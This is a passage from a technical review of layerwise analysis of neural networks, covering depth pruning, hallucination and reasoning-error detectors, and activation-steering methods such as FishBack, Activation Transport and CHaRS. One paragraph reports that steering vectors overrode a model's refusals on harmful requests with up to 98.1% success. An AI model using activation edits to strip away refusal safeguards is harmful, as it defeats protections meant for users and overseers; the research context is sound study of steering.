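| Multiply-and-add operations (millions) | 140 | 65 |
| Time to process an input (ms) | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| Training time (minutes) | 30 | 40 |

Four other depth-reduction methods reached between 88.8% and 90.6%, but they did not reduce the number of operations, because they remove nonlinearities and leave the layers in place. LaCoOT performed worse on MobileNetV2, which is already compact.

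The Wasserstein distance may not be essential to this success. A block that swaps "true" and "false" has a distance of zero, so in principle the penalty could leave such a block in place and the ranking would select it for deletion. Penalising the average length of the steps would prevent this and needs no optimal pairing. The distance also isn't needed to choose the blocks, at least in a small network. ResNet-18 has only four blocks that LaCoOT can remove, so one could test each deletion directly in four runs.

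Quétu and colleagues also fine-tuned DiT-XL/2, an image generator with 28 blocks, for 5,000 steps with the penalty. They measured quality by FID, which is lower when generated images are more like real ones. The intact generator had an FID of 2.9. With two blocks removed, FID was 56.2 with the fine-tuning and 118.6 without it.

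## Detecting errors from layerwise measurements

If right and wrong answers take different routes through a model's layers, the route could warn of an error before anyone checks the answer. To be useful, such a warning has to beat one that the model already provides, its confidence in its own output. For an answer of m tokens, a common measure of confidence is the average log-probability

$$\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\log p(y_k\mid y_{<k},x)$$

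where x is the prompt and $y_k$ the k-th token. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, it is −0.84. The model computes these probabilities anyway, so the measure costs almost nothing. Some studies use the entropy of the output probabilities instead.

In principle, errors should be at least as detectable from earlier layers as from later ones, since later layers can lose information but not add any. However, the signs of an error are hard to find in the earlier activations. A detector that learns these signs from answers marked right or wrong should also beat a plain probe trained on one layer with the same answers.

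Most studies evaluate detectors by AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher error score than a right one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. If two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two right ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the wrong answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

### Attention patterns in translation

Translation models sometimes produce hallucinations, meaning translations detached from the source sentence. As the model writes each word, it spreads attention weights that sum to 1 over the source words. In *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022) averaged these weights over the whole translation, using only the decoder's last layer. They then measured Wasserstein distances from the resulting distribution to two kinds of reference distribution.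 The method transports attention weights rather than layer activations, and it doesn't compare layers.

The first reference gives every source word equal weight, because in many hallucinations the attention concentrates on a few irrelevant tokens, such as a full stop. The distance treats all pairs of different words as equally far apart, so it equals the share of the weight that has to move to match the reference. For weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 0.45.

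The second reference is a set of attention distributions from good translations of similar length. The score is the average distance to the four nearest distributions in this set. Moving weight between words that are farther apart adds more to the distance. A combined detector uses the first score when it is extremely high and the second otherwise.

These are the AUROCs on 3,415 translations from German to English, which people had checked for hallucinations.

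| Detector | All hallucinations | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.834 | 0.956 | 0.802 | 0.711 |
| Distance to equal weights | 0.804 | 0.964 | 0.722 | 0.698 |
| Distance to good translations | 0.842 | 0.882 | 0.776 | 0.878 |
| Combined | 0.872 | 0.966 | 0.789 | 0.857 |
| LaBSE, a separate model that compares sentence meanings | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.897 | 0.846 |

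The combined detector beats confidence overall, but nearly all of its advantage comes from translations that repeat words or phrases. A simple search for repeated phrases might catch many of those too, but the main comparison includes neither such a search nor a trained probe. At a threshold that catches 90% of hallucinations, the combined detector also flags 48% of the other translations, compared with 59% for confidence and 27% for LaBSE. Guerreiro and colleagues report similar patterns for translations from Romanian and Nepali, made by other models.

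*Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) extended the analysis of the German translations to all six layers, numbered 0 to 5. For fully detached hallucinations, the distance to equal weights had an AUROC above 0.93 in layers 1 to 4, but only 0.58 in layer 0 and 0.75 in layer 5. Strongly detached and repetitive hallucinations were harder to detect, with AUROCs no higher than 0.67 in any layer. In layer 5 their AUROCs were below the chance level of 0.5, at 0.46 for strongly detached hallucinations and 0.37 for repetitive ones.

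They attribute this to layer 5 concentrating its attention whatever the quality of the translation. That would account for an AUROC near 0.5, but not for one of 0.37. The original score, which also used the last layer, had AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.70 for the same two types, so the reversal must depend on how one computes the distance.

A likely reason is the order of averaging. Guerreiro and colleagues averaged the weights over the translation and then measured one distance, whereas Onyshchuk and colleagues measured a distance for every word written and averaged those. Suppose a correct translation attends only to the first source word, then only to the second, then only to the third. Its attention is as concentrated as possible at every step, but the average over the three steps is perfectly even. A hallucination that attends to the full stop throughout is concentrated by either method, so only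 averaging the weights first distinguishes the two. (The two papers also assign different costs to moving weight, which may contribute.)

The best detector of fully detached hallucinations in the extension measures how much the source word with the most attention varies from step to step, and doesn't use transport. In these hallucinations, the same word gets the most attention at almost every step, so the detector reaches an AUROC of 0.957. Output confidence had already reached 0.956 on practically the same translations, and Onyshchuk and colleagues don't compare their detectors with confidence or a probe.

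The method mostly fails on summaries. On 1,116 summaries of news articles, its accuracy, averaged across the faithful and unfaithful classes, was 57%, compared with 50% for guessing and 72% for MiniCheck, a model trained for the task. The 57% is slightly inflated because Onyshchuk and colleagues chose the threshold on the same summaries. A classifier trained on transport features from one news source scored 44% on the other, which is worse than guessing. The researchers argue that a summarizer can attend to the right words and still misrepresent them. For example, if a summary turns a company's three-million-dollar loss into a profit, the attention may look normal.

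*Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models* (Ding, Hu and Fan, 2026) uses transport to measure distances between several answers to the same prompt. Its detector therefore depends on how varied the answers are, not on what happens between layers.

### Predictions at every layer

A second group of detectors uses the logit lens, which converts each layer's activation into a next-token prediction. *LayerLens*, Rathi's 2026 master's project at the University at Buffalo, tracks the rank of the correct next token through the layers of the small model Qwen3-0.6B. Its error score combines how steadily the token's rank improves, how early the token enters the top 100 and how many layers it spends in the top ten. On 32,453 tokens, the score had an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.778 for output confidence.

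This isn't a usable detector, because computing the score requires the correct token. Anyone who knows that token can check whether the model predicted it, which would give a perfect AUROC for exact matches. Rathi also fitted the weights of the three features on the full collection of texts. Where the model's confidence was between 0.4 and 0.6, confidence did much better than the new score (0.837 against 0.601).

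*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) measures the entropy of each layer's prediction, which doesn't require the correct answer. It applies the logit lens to three vectors per layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. A 28-layer model yields 84 entropy values per answer, and a small classifier learns from labelled examples which patterns go with errors. The tests covered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets.

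| Detector | Lowest and highest AUROC in 12 tests |
|---|---|
| TriLens | 0.81 to 0.94 |
| ICR Probe, which summarizes each layer's update to the residual stream | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| Classifier on activations from selected layers | 0.70 to 0.83 |
| Perplexity | 0.53 to 0.75 |

Zhang and colleagues presented ICR Probe at the ACL conference in 2025, but the figures here come from Yang and colleagues, who reran it. The ordinary classifier on activations beat TriLens in one of the 12 tests, Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA (0.830 against 0.810). TriLens had an average AUROC of 0.848 on datasets it was not trained on, compared with 0.678 for the ordinary classifier. Each language model had its own detector, so these tests don't show whether a detector trained on one model would work on another.

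The comparison with confidence favours TriLens, because it learned from thousands of labelled answers and perplexity used none. The detectors also scored answers supplied to the model, not ones it wrote itself. A classifier could therefore learn how wrong answers in a dataset tend to differ from right ones, for example in length, rather than how a model behaves when it is about to make a mistake. The good results on new datasets make this less likely, unless right and wrong answers differ in the same ways there.

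### The shape of the path

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, built a detector that needs no labels and scores the answers a model writes itself. They average the activations of an answer's tokens at each layer and compute

$$\frac1L\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{\lVert\bar x^{(l+1)}-\bar x^{(l)}\rVert}{\lVert\bar x^{(L)}-\bar x^{(0)}\rVert}-\frac{\theta(\bar x^{(l)},\bar x^{(l+1)})}{\theta(\bar x^{(0)},\bar x^{(L)})}\right)$$

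where θ is the angle between two activations. The score is high when the path is long compared with the straight line between its ends but the activations turn little along the way. In Qwen2-7B, where they first looked for a pattern, right answers had longer paths and smaller angles than wrong ones.

A second version combines length and angle differently. Over seven models, its AUROC averaged 0.75 on mathematics and 0.64 to 0.65 on reasoning, knowledge and reading comprehension. Output entropy averaged 0.66 on mathematics and 0.55 to 0.59 on the rest. The second version therefore did better on average in every category, but a score with an AUROC of 0.64 still ranks more than a third of the pairs wrongly. For Qwen1.5-7B on mathematics, the first version, given in the formula, had an AUROC of only 0.38, compared with 0.77 for the second. Without labels, a user could not have known that the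 first version was ranking most pairs wrongly.

The advantage over confidence did not appear in an independent comparison. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B solve problems step by step and tested how well various scores identified the wrong steps.

| Score (AUROC) | Boolean logic | Arithmetic | School maths problems |
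|---|---|---|---|
| Highest output probability | 0.588 | 0.619 | 0.549 |
| Energy, computed from the output logits | 0.511 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| Wang and colleagues' path score, better version | 0.532 | 0.694 | 0.536 |
| CoT-Kinetics, another path score | 0.536 | 0.608 | 0.565 |
| Linear probe | 0.529 | 0.542 | 0.559 |

On every task, at least one output score beat both path scores, but which one did so varied. Energy was the best of the simple scores on two tasks here, but one of the worst in Wang and colleagues' tests, where it averaged 0.53 on mathematics. The path scores were also at a disadvantage because their inventors designed them for whole answers, not single steps.

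Path measures may partly reflect the type of question rather than whether the answer is wrong. Pandey and colleagues found that paths curved much more for reasoning prompts than for small changes of wording, but they didn't compare right answers with wrong ones. If a model makes more mistakes on reasoning questions, a curvature score could predict errors across a mixed set of questions but be useless for distinguishing right and wrong answers to the same question.

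### Finding the first wrong step

In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) follow a solution from one reasoning step to the next at a single layer, the last one. Their theory scores each step by the transport cost between its features and the distribution of correct steps. A single point allows only one coupling, so there is nothing to optimise, and the squared distance from a point x to a distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ is

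$$W_2^2=\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$$

If correct steps lie at −1 and 1 and a new step lies at 3, the cost is (16 + 4)/2 = 10, or 3² + 1. The 1 is the same for every new step, so this cost ranks steps in the same order as their distance from the average correct step.

The practical detector is a recurrent network trained to imitate a version of the detector that has access to the labels. It clearly beats a linear probe on the datasets it was trained on.

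| AUROC | ProcessBench | PRM800K | HaluEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical detector | 0.750 | 0.998 | 0.884 | 0.965 |
| Linear probe | 0.678 | 0.913 | 0.786 | 0.900 |
| Output entropy | 0.571 | 0.545 | 0.508 | 0.644 |

Some of this lead may come from a step's position. Every step after the first error counts as wrong, so later steps are wrong more often. The recurrent network could use this pattern because it processes the whole solution, while the probe processes one step at a time. On ProcessBench, the network located the first error in only 34% of solutions, compared with 46% for output entropy.

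It also doesn't transfer to other models or datasets. When Alvarez and Baheri trained it on one language model and tested it on another, the AUROC fell from about 0.94 to between 0.33 and 0.59. This is expected because the network takes activations directly as input, and different models have different activation coordinates. When they left one dataset out of training, the AUROC on that dataset was 0.51 to 0.63.

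The version with access to the labels centres each solution on the average of its correct steps, so it uses the labels it is supposed to predict. If a solution has only one correct step, that step becomes exactly zero. This version kept an AUROC above 0.90 on every language model, which Alvarez and Baheri take as evidence of a geometric signal that the models share, but some of the stable performance could come from the centring alone.

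Linear probes scored much higher here, and in Yang and colleagues' tests, than the 0.53 to 0.56 that Zhao and colleagues found. One difference is that Zhao and colleagues used only steps the model itself had written, while benchmarks such as PRM800K supply finished solutions. A model may recognise mistakes more easily in someone else's text than in its own, so results on supplied text probably overstate how well a detector would work in use.

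### Prediction without explanation

A detector can predict errors without revealing how the model produces them. If a model usually gets questions about obscure people wrong, a classifier that only recognises such questions will predict many of its errors. The layer where a detector works best also may not be where the error arose. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the most informative layer ranged from the early layers to almost the last, depending on both the model and the dataset.

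To get closer to the cause of errors, Zhao and colleagues replaced each MLP in Llama 3.1 8B with a transcoder, a substitute trained to give nearly the same output using a few active features at a time. For each reasoning step, they built a graph of which features influenced the output. They then trained a classifier to detect errors from statistics of these graphs. Its AUROC was 0.76 on Boolean logic, 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on school maths, better than every score in the table above.

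Even so, it would raise too many false alarms on Boolean logic, where only 0.2% of steps were wrong. At the threshold that catches 95% of errors, it also flags 79% of correct steps. In 10,000 steps, it would find 19 of the 20 errors and wrongly flag about 7,900 correct steps. It also transferred poorly between tasks. After training on arithmetic, it scored 0.57 on school maths, while energy scored 0.63 with no training. Zhao and colleagues consider it too computationally demanding for routine checking and present it as a research tool.

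The researchers used this method to correct a mistake. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the 7 inside the parentheses. The classifier flagged that step, and the graph contained an unusually active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model added 7 to 14 and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected a second error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

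These interventions show that the features affected the answers, which an AUROC cannot show. But they are two selected cases, and a last-layer feature acts just before the output. Suppressing one that promotes multiplication may only stop the model from writing a multiplication sign, without changing what led it to choose multiplication.

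## Steering with transport maps and the Fisher metric

Zhao and colleagues had to find the feature responsible for the mistake before they could correct the sum, but most steering methods need only examples. A researcher collects some texts that show a behaviour and some that don't, averages each group's activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other. Adding a multiple of this difference of means to the model's activations pushes the model towards the behaviour. If toxic comments average (0, 1) and harmless ones average (4, 1), the difference is (4, 0), and adding it steers the model away from toxicity.

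The vector contains everything that distinguishes the two groups on average. If the harmless comments are also longer, the edit may lengthen the model's answers. Even a vector that captures only toxicity may disturb unrelated predictions once the later layers process the edited activation. Geometry might therefore help find a better direction or limit off-target change. Researchers have mostly used optimal transport for the first and the Fisher metric for the second.

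### The cheapest step

The natural-gradient step that Picozzi used raises a score with gradient q by a chosen amount r at the lowest output change. Under the pullback Fisher metric G, a small step δ costs $\tfrac12\delta^\top G\,\delta$ nats. At the cheapest step, δ*, the gradient of this cost, Gδ*, has to be a multiple of q, because otherwise a small sideways move could lower the cost without changing the score. So δ* is the multiple of $G^{-1}q$ that raises the score by r, and its cost is

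$$\frac{r^2}{2\,q^\top G^{-1}q}$$

Any other step with the same effect on the score has the form $\delta^* + e$, where $q^\top e=0$. Because $G\delta^*$ is a multiple of $q$, the cross term $e^\top G\,\delta^*$ vanishes. The quantity $\tfrac12 \delta^\top G\,\delta$ for this step is therefore its value at $\delta^*$ plus $\tfrac12 e^\top G e$, which is never negative.

For example, let G be the diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1, and let q = (1, 1) and r = 1. All three steps below raise the score by 1.

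| Direction | Step | Cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Along q, the ordinary gradient | (0.5, 0.5) | 12.6 |
| Along a difference of means of (1, 3) | (0.25, 0.75) | 3.4 |
| Along $G^{-1}q$ | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.50 |

The cheapest step avoids the first coordinate, to which the output is very sensitive. The difference of means does better than the gradient here because it happens to lean the same way. (The quadratic formula isn't accurate for changes as large as 12.6 nats. With r = 0.1, every cost is a hundredth as large and the ratios stay the same.)

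Wang and colleagues, who developed the steering method FishBack, prove a limit on this reduction. If the largest eigenvalue of G is κ times the smallest, the squared length of the gradient step under G is at most $(\kappa+1)^2/4\kappa$ times that of the shortest step with the same effect on the concept. For κ = 100 the limit is 25.5, which the example reaches. If q were (1, 0), both methods would take the same step. A large reduction therefore requires both very unequal eigenvalues and a concept direction that mixes sensitive and insensitive directions.

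### Dual steering at the final layer

The formula minimises the total change in the output, including the change we want. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (ICML 2026), Park, Nief and colleagues worked out when this also minimises the unwanted part. They edit the model's last activation x, which is followed only by the output matrix and the conversion to probabilities, so they can treat large steps exactly.

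As before, $\bar w(x)$ is the average output vector under the model's prediction at x. A linear probe with weights β reads the concept from x. Ordinary steering adds a multiple of β to x. Dual steering looks for the activation x′ whose average output vector has moved along β:

$$\bar w(x')=\bar w(x)+t\,\beta$$

The first part of the theorem says that if an activation x′ has the smallest KL divergence from the original prediction among all activations with a given probe score, it satisfies this equation. This is because the gradient of that divergence with respect to x′ is $\bar w(x')-\bar w(x)$, which must be a multiple of β at the minimum, just as Gδ* had to be a multiple of q. For small steps, dual steering is the step δ* with the final-layer metric H in place of G.

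To see what happens to unrelated tokens, suppose a model completes "He is my" with "father" (54%), "mother" (6%) or "friend" (40%), and we want to turn male words into female ones. Let β be the output vector of "mother" minus that of "father", and assume "friend" is neutral between them.

| Probability (%) | father | mother | friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 54 | 6 | 40 |
| Ordinary steering, halfway | 23.7 | 23.7 | 52.6 |
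| Dual steering, halfway | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Either method, at 90% female | 6 | 54 | 40 |

Ordinary steering multiplies the probability of "mother" and divides that of "father" by the same factor, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Halfway through the steering, some of the probability has moved to "friend". Dual steering moves probability directly from "father" to "mother".

The second part of the theorem generalises this, but only under the strong assumption that the model's predictions factorise, meaning that the concept is independent of everything else the token expresses. For example, if "mother" gets a tenth of the combined probability of "father" and "mother", "aunt" must get a tenth of the combined probability of "uncle" and "aunt". In that case, the step that changes the whole output least also changes the off-target part least. The theorem also assumes that the probe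 score alone determines the probability of the concept, even far from the data used to train the probe. Park and colleagues acknowledge that either assumption may fail in practice.

The experiments used Gemma-3-4B, a language model, for changes of verb form and from English to French, and MetaCLIP-2, which matches pictures with captions. At the same level of the target concept, dual steering generally preserved off-target predictions better than ordinary steering. Ordinary steering worked best when the direction was the difference of means of the activations, the usual choice in practice. For several concepts it then leaked almost no probability and kept the off-target divergence low, although it could still reorder the unrelated tokens.

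The equation can also have no solution. If the model gives "mother" almost no probability, H has almost no variance in the direction from "father" to "mother", and no small step moves the average output vector in that direction. Park and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to H, so that steering first makes the model's prediction less certain.

The larger limitation is that the method edits only the final layer, after the model has finished processing the text. People usually steer at hidden layers, which Park and colleagues leave to future work.

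### FishBack at hidden layers

Wang and colleagues extend the method to a hidden layer by pulling back both the probe and the metric. If J is the Jacobian of the later layers, the gradient of the probe score is $q=J^\top\beta$ and the pulled-back metric is G. FishBack takes up to 30 steps, updating q and the metric along the way.

Wang and colleagues found that the metric G was far from the ordinary Euclidean metric at every layer they measured. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 neurons per layer, the closest multiple of the identity matrix differed from G by at least 97% of G's size, which corresponds to an effective number of sensitive directions between about 6 and 34. For Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which have 4,096 neurons per layer, a related measure gave only 3 to 6, but they computed it using only the 50 most sensitive directions.

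The experiments steered three verb forms, turning "run" into "runs", "running" or "ran". Each method had to raise the new form's share of the verb probability to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Two methods were compared only where both had reached the same share in the same text. Off-target change is how much the relative probabilities of the remaining tokens changed. The table gives each alternative's median off-target change divided by FishBack's. For the two larger models, it covers the early and middle layers.

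| Alternative | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Difference between one pair of prompts | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| FishBack's procedure without the metric | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best of five existing methods in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

The third row is the ablation, which steps along q to isolate the contribution of the metric. The last row compares FishBack with whichever existing method did best on each text, which is a demanding standard because nobody knows in advance which method that will be. FishBack won about two thirds of those comparisons, and about 70% of those against the ordinary difference-of-means vector.

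The off-target divergence in the theorem has three parts: probability leaking between the verbs and the other tokens, changes among the verbs, and changes among the other tokens. The experiments measure only the last. In the "father" example, this measure would miss the leak, because "friend" is the only other token and always makes up 100% of the rest. Wang and colleagues selected texts in which the three most likely next tokens were all forms of the test verbs, with at least 70% of the probability between them. This conflicts with their argument that the last part dominates because the concept tokens carry little probability in these texts. It also means that the ratios describe only changes among tokens that share the remaining 30% or less.

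In the larger models, FishBack's advantage nearly disappears in the deepest layers tested. The table below compares FishBack with six alternatives on three verb forms and counts, for each layer, the comparisons in which FishBack was significantly better.

| Model and layer | Largest eigenvalue of G relative to smallest | Cosine between the solved step and q | Significant comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
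| Llama-3-8B, 8 | 12,000 | 0.71 | 15 of 17 |
| Llama-3-8B, 16 | 4,000 | 0.75 | 10 of 18 |
| Llama-3-8B, 24 | 3,900 | 0.82 | 1 of 18 |
| Qwen3-8B, 6 | 120,000 | 0.68 | 15 of 18 |
| Qwen3-8B, 18 | 18,000 | 0.76 | 18 of 18 |
| Qwen3-8B, 27 | 2,900 | 0.87 | 2 of 18 |

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the metric becoming more even with depth, which lowers the upper bound on the saving. This explanation fits Qwen, but in Llama the eigenvalue ratio is nearly the same at layers 16 and 24.

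Another possible explanation is that FishBack modifies the step that changes the output least before applying it. That step can make too little progress along q, so Wang and colleagues keep only the part at right angles to q and combine it with q in fixed proportions. The cosine between the applied step and q is always 0.3 on GPT-2 Small and 0.5 on the larger models. In the two-dimensional example, the least-change step has a cosine of 0.71, and fixing the cosine at 0.5 gives (−0.37, 1.37). This changes the output by 7.6 nats, compared with 12.6 for the gradient and 0.50 for the least-change step. Fixing the cosine at 0.3 raises the change to 61.6 nats.

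Under the quadratic formula, a step with its cosine fixed at 0.5 outperforms the gradient step only if the solved step's cosine is below about 0.76. In the table, the early and middle layers are at or below that threshold, and the two deepest are above it. On GPT-2 Small the threshold is 0.53, the measured cosines were between 0.13 and 0.45, and the fixed-cosine step had the advantage at every layer. These are medians and the formula is for small steps, so the match could be a coincidence. Applying the solved step unchanged in the deep layers would test this.

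The same fixed proportions complicate a test of whether the later layers matter. Wang and colleagues applied the final-layer metric H at hidden layers without carrying it back through J. This caused 1.4 to 3.6 times as much off-target change as the full metric in GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-8B, while too few cases were comparable on Llama. But on the larger models, the steps solved with H had cosines of 0.90 to 0.95 with q, so fixing the cosine at 0.5 made their component perpendicular to q much larger than in the original solution.

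FishBack uses geometry more convincingly in one respect, because its metric depends on what the later layers do with an edit. Its results suggest that even the local slopes of those layers at the current activation help identify which edits will disturb other predictions. The slopes don't show how the later layers produce the verb form, and any two networks with the same slopes and output probabilities at that point would have the same metric there.

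On the larger models, FishBack also needs the equivalent of about 280 partial runs of the model for each text before it takes a step, whereas a difference of means is one stored vector that works for every text. The tests depend on lists of paired tokens such as "run" and "runs", which don't exist for honesty or toxicity.

### Moving one set of examples onto another

In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) use optimal transport to steer a model's activations. In their method, Activation Transport, they look for a map that carries the distribution of activations for toxic texts onto the distribution for non-toxic texts at the same layer.

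If both clouds are Gaussian with equal covariances, the Gaussian transport formula given earlier reduces to a shift by the difference of means. Activation Transport can also change the spread of each neuron's values. For each neuron separately, it sorts the values in both sets, pairs them in order, and fits a straight line to the pairs. Suppose a neuron has the values 0 and 2 on toxic texts and 5 and 6 on harmless ones. Shifting by the difference of means, 4.5, sends the toxic values to 4.5 and 6.5. The fitted line halves each toxic value and adds 5, which gives exactly 5 and 6.

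A strength λ between 0 and 1 sets the fraction of the way each value moves to its destination. When steering several layers, Rodríguez and colleagues fit the maps in order, running the examples through the layers already steered before fitting the next map.

Treating neurons separately takes little compute but ignores how they vary together. Suppose two neurons have activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) on toxic texts, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) on harmless ones. Each neuron takes the values 1 and −1 in both sets, so neither neuron's map changes anything, even though the two sets share no points.

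The extra flexibility made little difference in the tests on language models. The table compares the fitted lines with a plain shift by the difference of means, applied in the same way across layers. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

| | No steering | Difference of means | Fitted lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations, Gemma2-2B (%) | 4.17 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Toxic continuations, Llama3-8B (%) | 5.80 | 1.38 | 1.35 |
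| TruthfulQA accuracy, Gemma2-2B (%) | 21.1 | 25.1 | 26.0 |
| TruthfulQA accuracy, Llama3-8B (%) | 25.5 | 32.9 | 33.2 |

The two methods differ by less than one toxic continuation in a run of 1,000 prompts. Both also lowered Gemma's score on the MMLU exam questions by 1.5 to 1.8 points. A clearer advantage of the fitted lines is that their strength is easier to choose. When Rodríguez and colleagues made Gemma write about a given concept, the effect of the fitted lines peaked near λ = 1, as the theory predicts, and 87% of the sentences contained the concept. The plain shift peaked at about λ = 2.5, a value that a user would have to find by trial.

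These maps connect the activations of two groups of texts within one layer, so they provide no evidence about how the network moves activations from layer to layer. Activation Transport could work well even if the layers moved every token along paths much longer than the optimal ones, and it could fail even if the paths were optimal. Its success supports the narrower conclusion that making toxic texts' activations resemble those of harmless texts also makes the continuations less toxic.

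In *SAKE*, Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025) use the full Gaussian map, including covariances between neurons, to update facts. They collect the last activations for many paraphrases and consequences of an outdated fact, collect them again with added context that makes the model give the new answer, and map the first set onto the second. At run time, they apply the map only to prompts close to that fact.

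A full covariance map doesn't necessarily limit off-target change. Wang and colleagues compared FishBack with five existing methods, including Representation Surgery, which uses an affine map of this kind. The median off-target change was 2.0 to 2.7 times FishBack's for Representation Surgery and 1.4 to 2.2 times for the difference of means. Each comparison used a different set of cases, so these results don't prove that the difference of means was better, but they show no sign that matching covariances helped.

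### Separate displacements for separate clusters

A concept may also take several forms. Toxic comments, for example, include threats, insults and obscenities. If these occupy different regions of a layer's activation space, a single vector moves them all in the same way. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHaRS, a method that gives each region its own displacement.

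1. Divide the activations of each set into k clusters and find the center of each.
2. Compute a smoothed optimal coupling between the toxic and the harmless clusters.
3. Give each toxic cluster a displacement $D_i$, from its center to the average of the harmless centers it is coupled with.
4. Move each activation by a mixture of the displacements, with more weight on nearby clusters.

In the released code for toxicity, the weight on cluster i is proportional to

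$$p_i\,e^{-\lVert x-\mu_i\rVert^2/(\sigma h)}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of toxic examples in the cluster, $\mu_i$ its center, h the median squared distance from x to the centers, and σ a setting that controls how strongly nearby clusters dominate.

Abdullaev and colleagues reported less toxicity with CHaRS than with the fitted lines of Activation Transport on three models. The rate was 0.53% rather than 0.67% on Gemma2-2B, 1.23% rather than 1.93% on Llama3-8B, and 1.03% rather than 1.80% on Qwen2.5-7B. They didn't compare CHaRS with the difference of means on this task.

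They did make that comparison on overriding a model's refusals. On Gemma2-9B-Instruct, CHaRS succeeded on 102 of 104 harmful requests (98.1%) and the difference of means on 95 (91.3%). For at least two models, the reported score is the best from trying several numbers of clusters, apparently on the same requests. They also tried pairing each cluster with its nearest counterpart instead of using optimal transport. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five clusters, transport succeeded on 95.2% of requests and nearest pairing on 76.9%, but when each method used its best number of clusters, transport led by one request.

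The missing comparison came in October 2026 from Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, who begins with a simple identity. If $m_S$ and $m_T$ are the average toxic and harmless activations, then for any coupling

$$\sum_i p_i\,D_i=m_T-m_S$$

The average displacement, weighted by cluster size, always equals the difference of means. The starting points average to $m_S$, and the destinations average to $m_T$ because each harmless cluster receives exactly its share.

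For example, suppose the toxic clusters are at 0 and 10 and the harmless ones at 2 and 14, all of equal size. The difference of means is 8 − 5 = 3. The optimal coupling gives displacements of 2 and 4, while a completely blurred coupling sends both toxic clusters to 8, giving displacements of 8 and −2. Both pairs average to 3, so an activation whose weights match the cluster sizes moves by the difference of means whichever coupling is used.

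At the code's default settings for toxicity, the weights nearly match. The clusters contain averages of whole texts, while steering acts on single tokens, which lie far from all the cluster centers and at similar distances from each. For the typical token, the distance factor differed between clusters by at most about 29%. The average displacement was within 3% of the difference of means.

Makarov then tested whether CHaRS and the difference of means behave the same, using the original code to steer every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B. Because a small test can miss a real difference, Makarov set margins before the run, ±10% for toxicity and ±2% for perplexity, and required the 90% confidence interval of the difference to lie inside them. The two methods passed all eight tests, one for each combination of model, strength and measure. When Makarov steered one layer at a moderate strength,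 about half of the prompts received identical continuations from both methods.

This result applies to the default settings for toxicity. Makarov didn't test refusals, for which Abdullaev and colleagues used the last token of each prompt, and didn't repeat their larger toxicity gains on Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. CHaRS did better than the difference of means on Granite when Makarov fitted it to last tokens for the toxicity task.

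The identity also suggests how to build a map that differs from the difference of means. Makarov formed 32 clusters from individual tokens, used a coupling with little smoothing, and made the nearest clusters dominate. With one layer steered at a strength of 3, this map left 37–39% less toxicity than the difference of means on Gemma and 51–61% less on Granite, over three random seeds. In the main run, the number of clearly toxic continuations out of 3,000 fell from 50 to 26 on Gemma and from 128 to 30 on Granite.

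Some of that gain could have come from steering more strongly, so Makarov also compared fluency at equal toxicity. The difference of means needs a strength of about 3.7 on Gemma and 4.4 on Granite to match the variant's toxicity, and the variant's perplexity is then 7% and 12.5% lower. The advantage remained when the models' weights were compressed to 8 and 4 bits. However, it was not significant at a strength of 1, and a strength of 3 raised perplexity on harmless prompts by 23–37%, whichever map Makarov used. Two other toxicity classifiers confirmed the gain on Granite, but only one of them confirmed it on Gemma, with a reduction of just 9%.

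It is unclear whether the variant works because it treats different tokens differently. Makarov also built a map from the same clusters and coupling that moves every token by almost the same vector, one slightly different from the difference of means. This nearly constant map left about 30% less toxicity than the difference of means on both models. The variant did significantly better than the nearly constant map on Granite but not on Gemma. Since the two maps differ in two settings, even the Granite result doesn't isolate the effect of treating tokens separately.

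The coupling does matter once nearby clusters dominate. With the smoothing used in the CHaRS code, the same variant turned the text into repeated fragments at a strength of 3. This may be partly because the blurred coupling would send both groups of tokens in the example above to the same point. But Makarov compared the sharp coupling only with a blurred one. Nobody has tried sending each toxic cluster in this variant to its nearest harmless cluster, or replacing the whole map with its average displacement. If either worked as well as the sharp coupling, the gain would not depend on optimal transport.
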